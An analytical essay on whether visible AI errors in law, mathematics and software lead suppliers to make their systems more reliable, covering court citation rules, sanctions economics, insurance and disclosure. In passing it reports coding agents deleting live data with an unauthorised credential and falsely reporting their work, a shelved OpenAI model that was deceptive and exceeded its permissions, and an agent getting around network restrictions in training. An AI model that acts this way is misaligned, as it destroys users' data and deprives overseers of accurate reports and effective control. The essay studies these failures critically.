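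The number of bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests in general. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. But in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature.

He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable setting because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Its developers gained much less in older code, where the increase after they adopted AI was too small to distinguish from chance.

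A deletion like the one at PocketOS might not affect any of these figures, because the agent sent the command directly to a cloud provider and there was no pull request to review or revert.

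## Whether visible errors raise the demand for reliability

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the route the agent had used. Optimists expect AI in formal domains to become reliable in much the same way: someone shows that a mistake happened, whoever lost by it complains, and a supplier fixes the cause. The argument has five premises:

1. Outsiders can demonstrate errors in formal domains.
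2. Demonstrated errors cost identifiable people or organisations something.
3. Those people or organisations can require reliability or pay for it.
4. Suppliers respond by making fewer errors, not by disclaiming or hiding them.
5. The improvement also reaches errors that nobody caught.

Liu and colleagues describe a legal version of this argument as the prevailing view. It held that false citations were a temporary problem that better models and well-publicised sanctions would solve. They reject it because the number of affected filings kept growing and newer models did not consistently invent fewer cases. Charlotin is closer to that view, since he credits better models for most of the fall in new court decisions on such errors during 2026.

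Demand for reliability, checking of AI output and the number of errors an AI system makes can change separately. Suppose a lawyer who fears a fine looks up every case cited in an AI-written draft and deletes three that don't exist. The court receives a brief without the invented cases, but the AI system made as many errors as before.

### How much outsiders can check

Anyone with a good legal database can show that a case does not exist. Other errors take far longer to show. For example, it took two weeks of detailed checking to find the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code.

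Suppliers also control how much outsiders can see. OpenAI withheld its written Yang–Mills proof for a month after announcing the result, so only the company and its chosen committee could check it for errors. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London in October 2026 told Hindustan Times that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress.

A group of mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, published its first recommendations in late September. According to International Business Times, the group asked AI companies to release results promptly, use established academic channels where possible, and disclose the model's name, the prompts and the computing costs. It also asked them not to use mathematical results as marketing.

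OpenAI consulted the group before releasing its 722 manuscripts in October and met some of these requests. It published estimates of the computing used, summaries of some of the model's reasoning and figures on how many problems it had tried. It withheld the prompts and the model's name, and put the manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. AGMAI did not endorse the results.

Disclosure helps outsiders find errors, but it doesn't reduce the number a model makes. Mathematicians also have less leverage than customers. They can refuse to read or endorse a proof, but OpenAI can publish it anyway.

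### What courts now require

Courts can set requirements that people who file documents must meet. The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (No. SC2026-0673, May 2026) makes anyone who signs a filing, whether a lawyer or a self-represented party, vouch for the authorities in it. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) proposes a similar duty.

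Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) describes the Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, as the first federal appeals court to require a human to verify every citation. California has passed a statute, SB 574, and Ontario has changed its rules of civil procedure.

The table applies each rule to the example from the first section, where a brief cites *Ames v. Corder*, a case about a commercial lease, for a rule about residential leases.

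| Rule | Status at the start of December 2026 | What the filer vouches for | Does it cover *Ames*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | In force since 15 June | Authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | Unclear |
| Ontario | In force since 1 September | Each authority is genuine and supports the stated point | Yes |
| Texas | Proposed, not final | Citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated" | Probably not |
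| Tenth Circuit | Starts 1 January 2027 | A human has checked that each authority exists, is accurately cited and supports the stated point | Yes |
| California | Starts 1 January 2027 | A responsible lawyer has personally verified every citation | Depends on what counts as verifying |

The Texas court says its rule is not meant for disputes about how to interpret existing authorities. A lawyer who had misread *Ames* could call the mistake such a dispute. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has clearer wording. It would require lawyers to make sure that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context".

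Several of these courts have moved away from asking whether a lawyer used AI. Florida's rule replaces various local orders that required lawyers to disclose or certify AI use. The Tenth Circuit's September draft covered only documents written with generative AI, but the final version covers every filing. Midpage, which sells legal research software, objected that the State Bar's proposal singled out AI. A rule limited to AI gives lawyers a reason to deny using it. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) recounts that the lawyers in Lnu v. Blanche denied using AI and called their errors typographical. Under a general rule, the court only has to find that the citation is false.

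All five rules apply to the people who file documents or give evidence, not to the companies that make the tools. Any pressure on those companies therefore depends on whether the people choose better tools.

### Who pays, and who can act on it

The person harmed by an error often did not choose the tool that made it. The Tenth Circuit may treat an issue as waived or dismiss the appeal, so a client can lose because the lawyer skipped a check. Few clients can inspect their lawyer's research methods.

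California's law puts the penalty for an error closer to the people who can prevent it. Courts may not sanction a represented client under the citation rule, and Arnold & Porter's *California’s New AI Law* (2026) explains that law firms are normally jointly responsible for violations by their lawyers and staff. A firm can try to prevent errors by buying a different tool or having someone check every brief.

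The same law gives lawyers a chance to avoid sanctions. According to Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law* (2026), an opponent must serve a sanctions motion at least 21 days before filing it, and cannot file it if the lawyer corrects or withdraws the brief in that time. This encourages quick corrections, but a careless lawyer could leave the checking to the other side.

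Opposing lawyers do not reliably catch errors either. In 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi, Sharion Aycock, sanctioned lawyers on both sides of a case for AI-assisted briefs that cited non-existent decisions. The Straits Times reports that she fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from her district for two years.

People without lawyers make up most of the American cases in Charlotin's database, and they are the least able to address the problem. Florida's rule requires them to vouch for their citations but does not give them access to a legal database to check those citations. Liu and colleagues recommend public access to legal data, automated checkers, and guidance on AI for people who represent themselves.

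### When checking is worth the money

Sanctions may encourage lawyers to look up cases without encouraging them to read them. To see why, suppose a lawyer is about to file an AI-written brief with 20 citations. The model invents or mismatches 1.23% of its citations, the lowest rate that Liu and colleagues measured in eight generations of ChatGPT models. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in the brief is

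1 − 0.9877²⁰ ≈ 22%

The other figures are invented, except for the $3,000 penalty, which is the median amount Vaquill found in cases involving American lawyers. The lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour.

| | Look up all 20 cases | Read all 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time and cost | 30 minutes, $150 | 5 hours, $1,500 |
| Error it prevents | Non-existent or mismatched case | Misstated holding |
| Chance the brief contains one | 22% | 30% |
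| Chance that someone else notices | 50% | 20% |
| Expected penalty avoided | $330 | $180 |

Looking up the cases saves more than it costs, but reading them does not. With these figures, fear of a fine alone would make reading worthwhile only if the penalty for a misstated holding exceeded $1,500 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2) = $25,000.

Lawyers have other reasons to read, including their duty to the client and the risk of losing their licence. In April 2026, the State Bar of California charged three lawyers with misconduct over invented citations, according to Daily Journal's *State Bar charges 3 attorneys over AI-generated fake citations* (2026). But any penalty does less to prevent errors that few people notice.

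It is too early to tell whether the new rules change behaviour. In August, Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reported that a Florida appeals court had found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, but he may have filed them before the June rule took effect. Recorded cases worldwide rose eightfold in the year to June 2026, while courts were imposing fines. But AI use also grew, and cases might have risen faster without the fines.

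### Refunds, insurance and safer platforms

A customer with a contract has more direct leverage than an opponent in court. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of an Australian government contract worth about A$440,000, after Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found errors in its report on the welfare system. The report cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model and left the recommendations unchanged.

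The government could demand a refund because it knew that Deloitte had written the report and how much it had paid. But it had accepted and published the report without noticing the errors, and the refund doesn't show that Deloitte's later reports contain fewer errors.

Some insurers have responded by refusing to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the loss with the insured firm, which may make the firm more careful, but the insurer no longer has a reason to reduce errors. Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. Armilla, for example, offers policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than expected. Pricing such a policy requires measuring how often the system fails, so such insurance creates demand for testing.

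Investors have also funded formal verification. Harmonic, which builds AI systems that write proofs in Lean, raised $120 million in November 2025. This shows that investors expect customers to pay for checked mathematics, though they may be hoping for new discoveries as much as for fewer errors.

Legal publishers have acted to stop false citations from spreading. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis keep invented citations in the text of a court's decision but remove the links, which on both services had sometimes led to a real case with the same volume and page number. Lexis also plans to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see what is wrong with it.

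Simple automated checks have become very cheap. In the ordinary version of Demir's test, where the right holding was always among the options, pplx-decider scored 88.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 88.2%, but pplx-decider cost about one fifty-fifth as much, or roughly one cent per 1,000 questions. Neither model read the cited opinions, and reading them would cost more. Still, price is little obstacle for a firm that wants a quick second check on which case to cite.

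Platforms that run agents have mostly made errors less harmful. Replit began keeping development databases separate from live ones after its agent deleted a customer's data. This separation can protect live data even if the model is as likely as before to issue the wrong command.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. It also did things it did not have permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work.

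These faults resemble the PocketOS agent's unauthorised use of a credential and the false report by Replit's agent.

The decision is good evidence that a supplier will sometimes delay a product because it is unreliable. It is weaker evidence for the argument about visible errors, because OpenAI found the faults in its own tests and has not attributed the decision to customer complaints. The company also had other reasons to be cautious that month. One of its agents got around network restrictions during training on 20 September, and OpenAI then paused much of its work with its most capable models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that this agent was a different model.

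Astra had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain as saying that it is hard to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. Customers who all say they want reliability may therefore want opposite things from a supplier. One who keeps getting half-finished code wants a more persistent agent, while one who has lost a database wants an agent that stops and asks.

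### Trust can fall while use rises

Suppliers would have a strong reason to reduce visible errors if those errors drove customers away, but software developers have mostly kept using AI. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who distrusted the accuracy of the output rose from 31% to 46%.

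These results are compatible, because an unreliable tool may still save time when checking is easy. A developer can run the code and throw it away if it fails. In Texas, the share of lawyers who use AI doubled between 2024 and 2026, despite the publicity about cases invented by AI. The mathematicians at the Royal Society meeting were excited by AI's progress and critical of the companies behind it, but their views may not represent those of mathematicians in general.

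In the experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose whether an algorithm or a human would make forecasts for them, and paid them according to the forecasts' accuracy. Participants who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human.

In this experiment, visible errors led people to choose a less accurate forecaster. A law firm might likewise drop a good citation checker after one embarrassing miss and go back to an associate who misses more errors.

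Later experiments by the same researchers qualify this result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Suppliers could therefore win back users by giving them more control, without making the system more accurate.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person, but these participants had not first seen the algorithm make mistakes. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger and colleagues, 2021) found that people relied less on an algorithm once they had become familiar with its errors, but that showing them it was learning offset this effect. This gives suppliers a reason to improve their systems and to make the improvement easy to see.

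The tasks in these studies were mostly forecasts and estimates. A chatbot also saves its user hours of writing, which may explain why lawyers and developers keep using tools they have seen fail.

### Have suppliers made fewer errors?

Liu and colleagues tested this directly for legal citations. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference.

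Early models got about 25% of citations wrong. The best GPT-4o version, from 2024, got 1.23% wrong, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% wrong. At GPT-5.1's rate, the 20-citation brief in the earlier example would have a 74% chance of containing at least one false citation, compared with 22% at GPT-4o's rate.

Newer models also put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases, which are harder to check. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had later been cited more than 500 times. For one GPT-4o version, that figure was 105. More specific cases can make a better argument, so users may prefer a model even though it gives the court more to verify.

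The test covers only free models without a legal database, up to late 2025. It shows that public embarrassment over invented cases did not produce steady improvement. The test can't show whether the large early fall came from user pressure or better models.

The table shows what each response has changed so far.

| Response | More demand? | More checking? | Fewer errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court rules | Yes | Required, but nobody has measured it | Not shown |
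| AGMAI's recommendations | Yes | Somewhat easier, because OpenAI disclosed more | Not shown |
| Deloitte's refund | Yes | An outsider had already checked | Only in the corrected report |
| Insurers' exclusions | Possibly, from firms left without cover | Not shown | Not shown |
| Cover for AI failures | Yes | Yes, to set the price | Not shown |
| Citation checkers | Yes | Yes | Fewer reached the user in Demir's test |
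| Investment in formal verification | Investors expect it | Yes | Fewer false steps in proofs that pass |
| Safeguards at Railway and Replit | Yes | No | Not shown; the same error does less harm |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Not shown | OpenAI's own tests | Kept a less reliable model from users |

Suppliers also disclaim errors. OpenAI's warning about the manuscripts without Lean proofs was honest and useful, but it left most of the checking to readers.

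### The errors nobody caught

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed that when an employer can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part can draw effort away from the rest. In their best-known example, a teacher paid by test results may neglect skills that the test does not measure. An AI supplier judged by how many of its invented cases reach the news has a similar reason to concentrate on preventing those and neglect misstated holdings.

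A hypothetical example shows how this could mislead someone who counts court cases. A group of briefs contains 60 invented cases and 40 misstatements of real ones. Opponents and judges notice half of the invented cases and a fifth of the misstatements. A new tool then removes 90% of the invented cases and none of the misstatements.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 60 | 6 | −90% |
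| Misstatements | 40 | 40 | None |
| All errors | 100 | 46 | −54% |
| Errors that someone notices | 38 | 11 | −71% |

Visible errors fall by 71%, but total errors fall by only 54%. Of the 46 errors that remain, 35 are silent, and nearly all of those are misstatements. Readers who come to trust the briefs more may check them less, which would make even more of the remaining errors silent.

Whether an improvement reduces silent errors depends on what it changes. Reading every cited case exposes both invented and misstated cases, so the Tenth Circuit's rule could reduce both if lawyers obey it. Retrieval mainly prevents invented cases. Lean catches invalid steps that no referee would have noticed, but not theorems mistranslated into Lean. Limiting an agent's access can prevent a deletion that nobody would have discovered for months, but not a wrong change to a record the agent is allowed to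 edit.

### How aviation learned from accidents

Aviation shows that visible failures can lead to improvements that also address failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could fly after air traffic control cleared them to approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

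In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of near misses. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that could punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

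Several other conditions helped. Pilots have their own lives at stake. Airliners carry recorders, so investigators do not have to rely on the crew's explanation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates independently of the airline and the manufacturer, and the regulator can order every airline to make the same repair. Airlines also record flights and flying hours, so investigators can calculate whether accidents are becoming rarer.

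Only some of these conditions hold for AI in formal domains. Courts investigate false citations in public and can punish the lawyer, but their rules do not require the AI supplier to change its model. No independent body has to investigate when an agent deletes a database, and near misses, such as the deletion of temporary tables described in the previous section, can go unrecorded.

Protection from punishment would also be harder to arrange in law than in aviation. A court can't easily excuse a lawyer who has misled it, because the opponent may already have been harmed by the mistake. Errors that lawyers find before filing are easier to deal with, since nobody has relied on them yet. But a firm that catches an invented case in a draft can delete it without telling the tool's maker or any other firm.
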